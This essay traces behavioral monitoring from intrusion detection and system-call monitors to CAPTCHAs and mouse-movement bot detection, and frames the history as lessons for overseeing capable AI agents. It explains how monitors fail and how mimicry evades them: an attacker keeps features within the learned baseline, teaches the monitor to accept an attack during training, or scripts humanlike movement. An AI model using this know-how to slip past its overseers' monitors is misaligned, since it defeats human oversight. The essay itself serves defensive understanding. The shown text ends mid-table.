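# What the bot-detection arms race teaches about behavioral monitoring of capable AI agents

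## How a monitor learns what is normal and flags the rest

Behavioral monitoring is a group of security methods for judging an actor by what it does rather than who it claims to be. The actor can be a person using an account, a program or a visitor to a website. A correct password shows only that someone has the password, so a behavioral monitor also tracks things like where a person logs in from and which files they then open, and raises an alarm if the behavior looks suspicious. Websites use such monitors to find automated visitors, or bots, and companies use them to find intruders who have an employee's password. The same methods could also help oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents can produce far more activity than their operators have time to read, so operators need a way to pick out the parts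 worth reading.

The methods grew out of intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that tries to notice break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson wrote that automated intrusion detection was about 20 years old.

### Known bad patterns and departures from normal

A pattern-matching monitor works from a list of known bad behavior. An analyst studies an attack and writes a signature, which describes the traces the attack leaves. The monitor raises an alarm whenever new activity matches a signature.

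A deviation monitor uses a baseline instead of such a list. The baseline is a record or statistical model of the behavior the monitor treats as normal, and the monitor flags whatever departs far enough from it, harmful or not. Security researchers usually call this anomaly detection.

The classic statement of the idea is Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She reasoned that exploiting a weakness in a computer system requires using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". Her model built a statistical profile of each user's expected behavior from audit records, the log entries that a computer writes as people use it. Recent behavior counted for more, so the profile would adapt as a user's habits changed. The model did not depend on any particular make of computer. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the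 Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace most later deviation monitors back to it.

When Lincoln Laboratory tested signature-based systems, which match known attack patterns, for DARPA, the US military's research agency, their detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. A deviation monitor can in principle detect a new attack, or an employee abusing legitimate access, because it needs no description of either. But it can only report that something is unusual, and someone else must work out what it is. If an intruder is already active while the monitor is learning, the intrusion also becomes part of its baseline. Axelsson notes that an attacker might even deliberately teach the system to accept his activities.

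Commercial products combine the two. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service for spotting hijacked work accounts, checks sign-ins against internet addresses linked to criminal and state-backed groups, and checks users' passwords against leaked ones. It also flags sign-ins whose location, device or browser is unfamiliar for that user.

### From raw events to an alarm

Account logins are a simple example. In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) replayed a year of login records from the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor through a deviation monitor to see whom it would have stopped. The records covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts.

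The raw events here are login attempts. Each comes with many technical details, which the monitor first reduces to features, the measured quantities it uses to compute its score. Wiefling and colleagues relied mainly on the internet address and the line of text with which a browser identifies itself. They derived further features from these, including the country, network operator, browser and device type.

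The baseline is the user's own past logins and those of all users together. Wiefling and colleagues used a formula that Freeman and colleagues published in 2016, and that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn appear to have used in some form. For each feature, the formula divides the share of all logins that show the observed value by the share of this user's logins that show it, then multiplies the results to get a score. A high score means that the login would be ordinary for users in general but unusual for this one.

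A hypothetical customer has logged in 100 times, 99 times from a desktop computer and once from a phone. She used Firefox 98 times and Chrome twice. At Telenor, about 35% of devices were desktops and 65% were mobile, while 3% of browsers were Firefox and 60% were Chrome.

- A login from a desktop with Firefox scores (0.35 ÷ 0.99) × (0.03 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.01.
- A login from a desktop with Chrome scores (0.35 ÷ 0.99) × (0.60 ÷ 0.02), or about 11.
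- A login from a phone with Chrome scores (0.65 ÷ 0.01) × (0.60 ÷ 0.02), or 1,950.

The full formula works on the same principle, but it also gives more weight to features that are hard to fake and lowers the scores of people who log in often.

Someone must now choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The desktop login with Chrome scores 11, so a threshold of 100 lets it pass and a threshold of 5 stops it. The right choice depends on whether the customer changed browsers or a thief is using his own desktop. Both logins would have the same features and therefore the same score, so no threshold can admit the customer and stop the thief.

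When a login looks suspicious, the site usually asks for further proof, such as a code sent by email, and blocks the attempt only if the risk looks high. Microsoft rates the risk as low, medium or high, according to how confident it is that an outsider knows the user's credentials.

A new account has no baseline, so Microsoft switches off its check for unfamiliar sign-ins for at least the first five days and relies on its other checks. It can switch the check off again after a long absence. Microsoft's test for implausible travel compares the distance between two sign-ins with the time between them, and its learning period lasts 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. In the Telenor data, a history of eight logins was enough for a stable setup. From that point, a monitor strict enough to stop 99.5% of attackers who imitated the victim's location and device would still challenge the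 median customer at fewer than half of their logins.

Baselines also become outdated because people replace their phones and update their browsers. When the monitor was set to stop 99% of those attackers, the average daily user had to give extra proof at every fourth login. People who logged in once a week or less had to do so almost every time.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and the threshold

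The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has a rate of 100% for both, and one that flags nothing has a rate of zero for both. Between these extremes, lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more bad cases but also flags more innocent ones.

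Wiefling and colleagues measured this trade-off. The table gives the median number of logins per challenge for a genuine customer with 12 earlier logins. It first covers attackers who sign in from anywhere in the world, then attackers who know the victim's location, device and browser. All the attackers have the right password.

| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers from anywhere | Attackers who know the victim's habits |
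|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | no challenges | 12 |

When attackers can come from anywhere, catching 99.5% of them instead of 98% triples the number of times the customer has to prove who she is, because the last few attackers are those who happen to resemble her.

Engineers plot this tradeoff as a curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve. Raising the detection rate without also raising the false alarm rate requires better features or a better baseline. When innocent and guilty behavior overlap on everything measured, as strong play and computer-assisted play can in online chess, no threshold will separate them.

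Pattern matching involves the same tradeoff, which depends on how the rule is worded. A more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent activity. Practitioners write rules that match a generalized characteristic in the hope of wider coverage, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the detection rules that security teams use, reports that such rules significantly increased analysts' workload.

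### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. Axelsson showed that when it is very low, even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 20 of which are bad. Its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 19.8 of the bad sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,980 innocent ones, so about 2% of the roughly 1,020 alarms are real. Axelsson used the same proportions in an example of a small computer network that wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of which showed signs of an intrusion.

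It is tempting to respond by improving the detection rate. The next table shows how little that helps.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 19.8 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 19.8 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 19.8 | 10 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

A monitor that misses nearly a third of bad sessions but rarely flags innocent ones produces alarms that are far more likely to be correct than those from a monitor that catches every bad session but flags innocent ones more often. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that in his setting it had to be below about 1 in 100,000. The deviation monitors he could find results for had rates at least ten times higher. How often an alarm is correct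 also depends on how rare bad sessions are. If one session in 100 were bad, about nine in ten alarms from the monitor in the first row would be correct.

In this example, the absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm, because fewer than one in a million sessions without an alarm is bad. But only 20 in a million sessions are bad to begin with, so the monitor achieves less than that figure suggests.

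The share of alarms that are real matters because people have to act on them. Drawing on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson judged that most people would have lost faith in a monitor by the time half its alarms were false. He admitted that his intrusion figures were assumptions, but later measurements from a working security team are worse than his example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 115 million alerts from the network monitor of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. A single break-in can set off more than a thousand alerts, and there were only 11 successful attacks in the whole period. Four of them could not have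 been discovered through the network alerts. This monitor used predefined rules, so the problem of rare events is not limited to monitors that look for deviations from normal behavior.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how much work it takes to handle. Telenor's security team identified 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about 7 in a million, though it may have missed others. At one of the settings that Wiefling and colleagues tried, the monitor stopped 68 of the 87 and challenged a customer with 12 past logins at about every sixth login. If that rate held for all 12.5 million logins, the monitor would issue about 2 million challenges to stop 68 takeovers. No security team could investigate that many alarms, but a website can easily email that many codes, and most customers will put up with typing one in now and then.

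### Abnormal and harmful are different properties

A deviation monitor measures only how far behavior is from a baseline, so it is useful only if that distance is linked to harm. Denning argues that attacks involve abnormal use. Anyone who acts on the alarms must also assume that abnormal use is likely to be an attack. Gates and Taylor argue that neither assumption holds reliably on large networks. Denning herself had left open whether the method could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes.

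A 1990 study of a university computer science department's network found several anomalies, including a graduate student's project, but none was malicious.

Scanning is the opposite case. A scanner tries one network address after another, looking for a machine with a weakness. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers made about 8 million such attempts on the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Organizations differ on whether scanning is an attack or a nuisance, but outsiders don't do it to help the network's owner. A monitor that took its baseline from that day's traffic would still treat scanning as normal.

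The gap between the two properties accounts for much of the noise that security teams complain about. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of 21 security practitioners, found that they attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", where the alarm correctly reports an event that has a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues placed 49% of the supercomputing center's alerts in this category. A more accurate sensor would not remove these alarms, because the analyst doesn't know why the person acted, and the monitor's features seldom include that information.

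Scanning looks normal because it is so common. An adversary can also make harmful conduct look normal on purpose, and knowing about the victim makes this easier. At Telenor, the monitor could stop 99% of attackers from anywhere while challenging the customer at every sixth login. Once the attackers knew the customer's location, device and browser, stopping 99% of them meant a challenge at every fourth login. The real takeovers were harder still to stop, and catching 90% of them meant a challenge at every login. Security researchers use the term mimicry for deliberately keeping the measured features inside the baseline while pursuing a forbidden aim, as attackers learned to do against monitors of program traces. Denning's argument assumed that an attacker has to behave abnormally, which may not hold when the watched party knows the baseline or can guess it.

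## Program traces and the first mimicry attacks

Early deviation monitors mostly profiled users, whose behavior is erratic. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed monitoring the behavior of programs instead. The group, based mainly at the University of New Mexico, drew on the immune system, which has to distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones. Within six years, other researchers had worked out how an intruder who knew such a monitor's baseline could do harm without deviating from it.

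### A baseline made of system calls

A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it needs the operating system to read a file, open a network connection or start another program. Each request to the operating system is a system call. Unix, the family of operating systems the group studied, had about 180 system calls, such as open, read and write. A trace is the list of calls a program makes, in order. An intruder who takes over a program needs system calls to do almost any lasting damage, so the trace is a good place to look for signs of an intrusion.

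The group monitored programs that run with full administrative rights, such as those that deliver mail or manage printers. A flaw in one of these can give an intruder control of the whole machine. These programs also do the same few jobs repeatedly, so their behavior varies much less than that of a person or an AI agent whose tasks change from hour to hour.

Suppose that a simple mail program reads a message, notes it in a log, then connects to another computer and sends it. Its normal trace might be:

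open, read, close, open, write, close, connect, write

The monitor slides a window along the trace and records every sequence that appears in it. A window three calls long gives six sequences:

1. open, read, close
2. read, close, open
3. close, open, write
4. open, write, close
5. write, close, connect
6. close, connect, write

These six are the baseline. Later the program produces a different trace:

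open, read, close, connect, write

This trace contains three sequences. The baseline includes the first, "open, read, close", and the last, "close, connect, write". It doesn't include "read, close, connect", because the program has never gone straight from reading a file to opening a connection. One sequence in three is abnormal, and whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold.

For each call, the 1996 monitor's baseline recorded which calls had come one place later, two places later and so on. This took less space than storing whole sequences, but it meant the monitor accepted some sequences that had never occurred in full. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) switched to storing whole sequences of ten calls. Both versions ignored timing and each call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open, so opening a harmless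 file and opening the password file counted as the same event.

### What the first experiments found

Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a widely used and complicated mail program. They built the baseline from 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as much normal variation as possible, including long, encrypted, forwarded and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the baseline had only about 1,500 entries, almost all of which appeared within the first 3,000 calls. When they compared other common programs against this baseline, between about 5% and 32% of the sequences were abnormal, so the baseline was specific to sendmail.

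They then recorded four kinds of successful intrusion, two failed attempts and one harmless fault. The table gives results for a window of six. The printer attack has its own baseline, built from the printing program lpr.

| Event | Abnormal share of the trace |
|---|---|
| A local user makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| An overlong log message lets the intruder's code run inside sendmail (four runs) | 1.5% to 4.2% |
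| A user overwrites someone else's file through the printing program | 1.4% |
| A remote user changes files through an old mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Two break-in attempts that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes forward mail to each other in an endless loop | 1.8% |

The monitor had no descriptions of the intrusions, but each one caused some deviation from normal behavior. The size of the deviation was a poor guide to harm, however. A threshold high enough to ignore the forwarding loop would also have missed the decode attack and one of the four runs of the log-message attack.

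The experiment also couldn't measure a false alarm rate. The group set no threshold and added anything new that a normal message produced to the baseline, so normal messages always scored zero. The group acknowledged that it still needed data from a mail server in regular use, and the 1998 study later collected traces from live systems.

The method detects an attack only if the attack makes the program produce an unusual sequence of calls. For example, Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who grabs a file after a program creates it but before the program restricts access to it, because the program carries on as usual. They also expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password.

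### Why six calls

The New Mexico group had found by trial that it needed a window of at least six calls to detect all the intrusions in its data, and other researchers adopted the number without knowing why it worked. One team found that a window of two did just as well on its own data. Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?* (2002) explained why the two results differed.

Their explanation relies on what they call a minimal foreign sequence, a sequence that is missing from the baseline although all its shorter parts are present. The made-up mail program has already produced one, "read, close, connect." That sequence is new, but "read, close" and "close, connect" both occur in the normal trace, so a detector with a window of two would have found nothing wrong.

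Tan and Maxion planted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols in artificial data and ran the New Mexico monitor with windows of two to fifteen. It detected every planted sequence that fit within the window and none that were longer. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't reveal the longer ones, because they produce no mismatches to count. A second monitor, which estimated how likely each symbol was given the ones before it, detected every planted sequence at every window length. It used the fact that the shorter parts of these sequences had been rare in the training data, whereas the New Mexico monitor checked only whether a sequence had been recorded, not how often.

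They then went back to the original sendmail recordings. The famous length of six came from one recording of the decode attack, whose only minimal foreign sequence was six calls long. Every other intrusion they listed contained a minimal foreign sequence of only two calls.

A defender has to choose the window length before the attack. Normal data alone can't show how long the window should be, because foreign sequences by definition don't occur in that data. A longer window covers more possibilities but requires a larger baseline, which takes longer to learn.

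Tan and Maxion added that nobody had shown that the attack caused the six-call sequence. It might have been ordinary behavior missing from the training data, in which case a well-known detection was a false alarm that coincided with an intrusion. They also asked whether someone who knew the monitor and its baseline could alter an attack so that its trace contained only normal sequences, or only foreign ones longer than the monitor's window. Their early results suggested this was possible.

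### Harm without a single mismatch

*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) traces the idea of mimicry against program monitors to a 2001 paper by David Wagner and Drew Dean, which mentioned it as a potential problem. Wagner and Soto developed the idea in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) and tried it on a working monitor called pH, which they chose largely because it was the only one whose source code they could get.

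In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest designed pH to respond to its own alarms by slowing the program down, with a delay that doubles with each recent mismatch. A single mismatch causes a delay too short to notice, while a cluster can hold a program up for hours or days. Most false alarms therefore do little harm, which matters when attacks are rare.

Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file-transfer server and confirmed that it detected an ordinary, publicly available attack. They then searched for a version of the attack that contained only sequences in the baseline. They found none, because the attack used some calls that never appeared in the baseline. Since an intruder can be flexible about how to get a result, they next allowed the attack to use a different method with a similarly harmful outcome. A few hours' work produced a sequence with no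 mismatches, which pH would have missed at any threshold.

The result has limits, most of which they listed themselves. They checked the sequence against the learned baseline but didn't run it as a real attack on a protected machine. They tested one attack on one server program with one monitor. They also assumed that the intruder could take over the program unnoticed and could predict its baseline fairly well, on the grounds that copies of the same software behave alike.

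In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji disputed that last assumption. They compared baselines for the same printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of New Mexico, and only 29% of the sequences in the MIT baseline also appeared in the New Mexico one, so a disguise made for one site might well fail at the other. They also pointed out that the disguised attack was 136 calls long, though only eight did the intruder's work, and that many software flaws don't leave room for so much foreign code. But they conceded that an intruder who can corrupt a program's memory can probably evade almost any system-call monitor if it is the only defense.

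Mimicry also requires control over which calls the program makes. Inoue and Somayaji re-examined the intrusions in the 1996 experiments and judged that only the log-message attack gave the intruder that control. The others exploited mistakes or forgotten features in the program's own code, so the intruder had to accept whatever trace the program produced.

### Why operators rarely used these monitors

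By 2010 researchers had published many deviation monitors, but few organizations relied on one. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out to explain this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wrote about network traffic monitors, but much of their argument also applies to program traces.

They argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks machine learning does well. Handwriting software learns from examples of every letter it must recognize, but a deviation monitor usually has examples only of normal behavior. That works in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal. The sendmail experiment was a closed world because its 112 messages defined normal mail. But on a working network, new and harmless things happen every day.

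A false alarm also does more harm than a shop's bad book recommendation, because it takes up an analyst's time. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between an alarm and an explanation of it. For example, an administrator who learns that the sequence "read, close, connect" is new still can't tell whether it came from theft or a software update.

Their other two points were that network traffic varies enormously, even within a single network, and that researchers had little realistic data for testing their monitors. The point about variety is weaker for programs like sendmail, whose baseline settled quickly, but the point about testing applies just as strongly. Forrest and colleagues recalled in 2008 that when they compared ways of modeling system calls, the choice of traces affected the results more than the choice of model.

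Sommer and Paxson didn't think evasion was the main obstacle. They reasoned that most attackers look for any easy target and won't study one victim's monitor. Inoue and Somayaji had already said much the same about program monitors. They pointed out that organizations willingly run virus scanners and firewalls that a determined attacker can get around, so they thought deviation monitors went unused because they needed training and were expected to raise false alarms.

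That convincingly explains why operators didn't adopt the monitors, but it explains little about how the monitors would have fared if they had. Attackers have no reason to evade a monitor that hardly anyone runs. Wagner and Soto predicted that attackers would start evading the monitors once they became common. The attack script they had picked more or less at random offered some support, since it already included a routine step for escaping a weak but widespread protection.

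### Richer features and tighter permissions

Designers can make mimicry harder by measuring more. Wagner and Soto advised them to monitor the arguments of system calls and to note which calls fail. Inoue and Somayaji report that a later monitor that examined arguments detected the sequence Wagner and Soto had found, because some of its calls had very odd arguments. Other researchers recorded where in the program each call came from, so that an intruder would have to imitate the program's position as well as its calls.

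More features usually mean more combinations for the monitor to learn, and any harmless combination it hasn't seen can cause a false alarm. Inoue and Somayaji argued that the effort to defeat mimicry had made monitors more prone to such alarms. But the effect depends on the feature. By their own count, pairing each call with its place in the program gives fewer combinations than recording sequences of calls, and Forrest and colleagues credit the pairing method with better detection and fewer false alarms. But adding the calls' arguments made one monitor run four to ten times more slowly.

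Some researchers derived the baseline from the program's code instead of learning it. Such a baseline includes every path the code allows, so a program running as written can't set off an alarm. But it also accepts any attack that misuses the program's own code, as most of the intrusions in the 1996 experiments did. In 1998, Hofmeyr and colleagues had already distinguished what a program normally does from what it could legally do. They wanted a baseline of normal behavior because a program that suddenly takes a legal path it doesn't normally use may be under attack.

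Another defense is to restrict what the program can do. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) described a tool called Systrace that gives each program a list of permitted calls, including their arguments. The list for a name server, which looks up the numeric addresses of websites, lets it accept requests on its usual channel and enter a couple of named directories. The operating system refuses anything that isn't on the list, so an intruder can't get a forbidden action through by surrounding it with normal calls.

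Someone still has to write the list of permitted actions, which brings back some of the old difficulties. Systrace can draft the list by recording a training run, but if an attack occurs during that run, the list will permit the attack's actions too. When the program later tries something new, Systrace can ask the user whether to allow it, but the user is no better placed to judge than an analyst responding to an alarm.

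Sana Security sold a product, Primary Response, that combined these approaches. It first tried to stop intruders from inserting their own code, which also removes the usual means of mimicry. It then blocked abnormal calls that changed files, and it learned the normal arguments for those calls. Forrest and colleagues describe it as a commercial version of their method, though the learned baseline was its second line of defense.

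Restrictions can't prevent harm that a program does through its permitted work. Wagner and Soto imagined a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The program normally handles that text, so a list of permitted calls would not stop the change, and the trace of calls would look the same as usual.

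## CAPTCHAs, from puzzles to scored behavior

An administrator can limit a mail program to a list of permitted actions, but a list like that does little to stop bots on a website, because they mostly do things that people are welcome to do, such as opening an email account or posting a comment, only thousands of times over. Websites first tried to keep bots out with a test, then started watching visitors' behavior once programs could pass it.

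### The wager behind the first tests

In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, cited this poll as one reason a site may need to know that a visitor is human.

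A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, that most people pass and that current programs fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It refers to Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Yahoo used a CAPTCHA that required people to type a distorted word before they could open an email account.

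Nobody can prove that such a test will always stop programs, since the human brain is itself a mechanism that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography, where a code's security may depend on a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, such as factoring very large numbers. A CAPTCHA would depend on an unsolved problem in AI. Sites could tell people from programs until someone wrote a program that passed, which would give AI a useful new ability. They called this a win-win situation, and conceded that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

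They also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, except for the random choices used to generate each puzzle. A test that relied on keeping its code or database secret didn't count as a CAPTCHA.

A CAPTCHA needed only a small gap between the pass rates of people and programs, because a site can repeat the test. If people pass 90% of the time and a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row lets through 81% of people and 1% of the program's attempts. More rounds, with a few failures allowed, separate the two further but take more of everyone's time.

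*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) reports that programs could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy by 2014. In that sense the wager succeeded, but the paper attributes the result to general advances in computer vision and machine learning, so the tests seem to have been broken mainly by AI progress that they didn't drive.

### Paying people to pass

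Attackers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for better software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this market as customers and as registered workers. Over about five months, they sent puzzles from popular websites to eight solving services. All but one got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

The cheapest CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 per 1,000 puzzles. Advertised pay for workers fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. At one service that published its workers' earnings, the top 100 earned an average of $47 in January 2010.

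Software struggled to compete with workers at these wages, and the owner of one solving service who had tried automation called it "a big waste of time". Attackers had to write programs that could recognize whatever puzzles websites invented, the reverse of virus scanning, where the defender has to recognize whatever attackers invent. Motoyama and colleagues considered a hypothetical program that costs $10,000 to develop and solves 30% of puzzles. It would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid $0.50 per 1,000, and sites rarely left a puzzle unchanged for that long. Sites could also detect a widely used program when the overall share of correct answers shifted over a few days.

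Krebs on Security (2012), a journalist's security blog, concluded that CAPTCHAs would be ineffective as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues agreed that CAPTCHAs didn't keep determined attackers out, but argued that they should be judged by how much they reduced attackers' profits.

Their example was email spam. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, opening an account costs a spammer a tenth of a cent. An earlier study of pharmaceutical spam had estimated that each message earned about $0.00001, so an account breaks even after 100 messages. If the email provider closes it after 50, the spammer spends $0.001 to earn $0.0005, and so loses money despite passing the test every time. If the price of solving halves, the provider has to close the account within 50 messages instead of 100. Motoyama and colleagues warned that the revenue figure came from a single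 study of a somewhat different kind of spam, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact number.

A site can therefore use a cheap test for everyone and save its expensive checks for accounts that are about to become profitable to an attacker. Google was already doing something similar in 2010, when it asked for confirmation by text message only after warning signs such as several new accounts from one internet address. Gmail accounts had sold for about $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, but they then became hard to find at any price.

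This defense works best against attackers who need thousands of small successes. It does little to protect a single valuable target, such as a bank account, because a tenth of a cent won't deter a thief who expects to empty it.

### From puzzles to risk scores

Once software could read distorted text, websites could make the text harder to read, but that also made it harder for people. According to *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016), Google redesigned reCAPTCHA, its widely used CAPTCHA service, to demand less effort from genuine users and to replace reading with tasks that were harder for computers.

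In the redesigned version, reCAPTCHA v2, a visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot". If evidence such as browsing history and mouse movements is convincing enough, the visitor passes. Otherwise Google asks the visitor to pick out images of, say, buses or crosswalks. The next version, v3, has no test and runs without the visitor seeing it. According to *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024), which summarizes Google's documentation, v3 analyzes how a visitor interacts with the website and computes a risk score. The website's owner chooses the threshold, and visitors who score below it may face restrictions.

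Researchers have had to test from the outside how Google weighs the evidence. Sivakorn and colleagues found that v2 relied heavily on tracking cookies, small files that let a company recognize a browser across visits. According to the survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), they showed that a browsing record produced entirely by software could be enough to pass the checkbox. Their program also solved about 71% of the image challenges.

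Plesner and colleagues measured how much a browser's record mattered. They had a program visit Google's demonstration page repeatedly, counting the image challenges it had to solve before it passed. In a browser with no history, it needed 8.4 on average and 58 in the worst case. With the cookies and history of a real, active user, the same program needed 2.7 on average and never more than 8. The program was equally good at recognizing images in both cases, so the improvement came from the record of the real user's behavior.

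A record could also count against a visitor. When the program kept returning from the same internet address, it passed easily about 20 times, then faced so many challenges that Plesner and colleagues stopped the run at around 200.

The program also had to solve about half as many challenges when it moved the pointer as when it clicked without moving it. Clicking without movement is an automation trace, a sign left by the software that carries out the action. Moving the pointer along a more natural curve instead of a straight line made no statistically significant difference, but with only 50 to 100 runs per setup, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

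These results are for v2, and Plesner and colleagues loaded the user's whole browsing record, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from cookies alone. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) also concludes that Google's risk analysis mainly uses tracking cookies, and argues that the true purpose of reCAPTCHA v2 is to collect data for advertising. The experiments strongly support the claim that v2 relies on cookies, but that reliance isn't evidence of Google's motive.

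A hidden risk score becomes less secure when attackers learn what it measures, so it breaks the rule von Ahn and colleagues set in 2003 that a CAPTCHA's security should not depend on secrecy. The score spares most people a puzzle, but it also exposes websites to mimicry, in which attackers imitate normal behavior. Wagner and Soto had tried mimicry on a program monitor in 2002.

### What separates a hand from a script

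Mouse dynamics is the study of how people move a pointer. When someone reaches for a button, one set of muscles speeds the hand up and an opposing set slows it down. The hand then makes small, slow corrections near the target. A simple script may instead move the pointer in a straight line at constant speed.

Some features summarize a whole movement, such as its duration, its average speed and the distance traveled compared with the straight-line distance. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) added features that describe how the speed changes along the way. It models a complete movement as the sum of several overlapping humps in speed, each produced by one muscular impulse and each rising quickly and trailing off more slowly. Six numbers describe each hump's size, timing and direction. The detector uses the maximum, minimum and mean of each number in each half of the movement,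 which makes 36 features, and the number of humps is the 37th.

Keystroke dynamics applies the same idea to typing. Its basic features are how long each key is held down and how much time passes before the next key press. People vary in both, while a simple script may fill in a form instantly or enter characters at perfectly regular intervals.

A programmer who knows this can write a script that moves more like a person. Acien and colleagues generated humanlike movements themselves to train the detector. They combined about 5,000 real movements, from 58 people who had clicked on a series of buttons, with 10,000 synthetic ones. Half of the synthetic movements came from formulas that varied the path and speed, and half came from a neural network trained to imitate the real movements. The table shows how often the detector classified a movement correctly.

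| Features | Trained on human movements only | Trained on human and synthetic movements |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple features from earlier work | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| The 37 features based on muscle control | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Both sets | 59.9% | 98.2% |

The detector in the middle column is a deviation monitor with human movement as its baseline, and it did only slightly better than chance (50%). The detector in the last column was trained on examples of what it had to detect. The extra features improved this detector but made the deviation monitor worse, as had sometimes happened with monitors of system calls.

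The neural network's movements looked very human to the eye, but the detector generally caught them more easily than movements generated by formulas. Behavior that looks natural to a person can still fall outside a monitor's baseline.

The 98.2% comes from a test that used synthetic movements from the same ten sources as in training. A real attacker may use a source that the defender has never seen. In a related experiment, detectors trained only on human movements and the neural network's imitations were right between 57% and 90% of the time on synthetic movements generated by formulas. *DMTG* (Liu and Cui, 2024) reports that a newer generator reduced detectors' accuracy by roughly 5% to 10% on average compared with other generators. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to typing, using a dataset of 136 million keystrokes to produce synthetic typing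 for training detectors.

Bot detection has one advantage over intrusion detection because bots are common. Suppose a detector misclassifies 1.8% of people and 1.8% of bots. If one visitor in 100 is a bot, only about 36% of its alarms are correct. Acien and colleagues cite a forecast that bots would account for more than 40% of web traffic, and at 40%, about 97% of the alarms would be correct. The share of bots differs from page to page, so a detector that works well on a login page under constant attack may raise too many false alarms elsewhere.

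Mouse movements may also help detect hired human solvers. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023) proposes comparing movements to detect when someone other than the user has solved a CAPTCHA. The method needs an average of 18.5 seconds of movement per sample, longer than many people take to pass a CAPTCHA.

### People and programs compared

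Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites, then compared their results with the best published results for software.

| Type of test | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Software's time (seconds) | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
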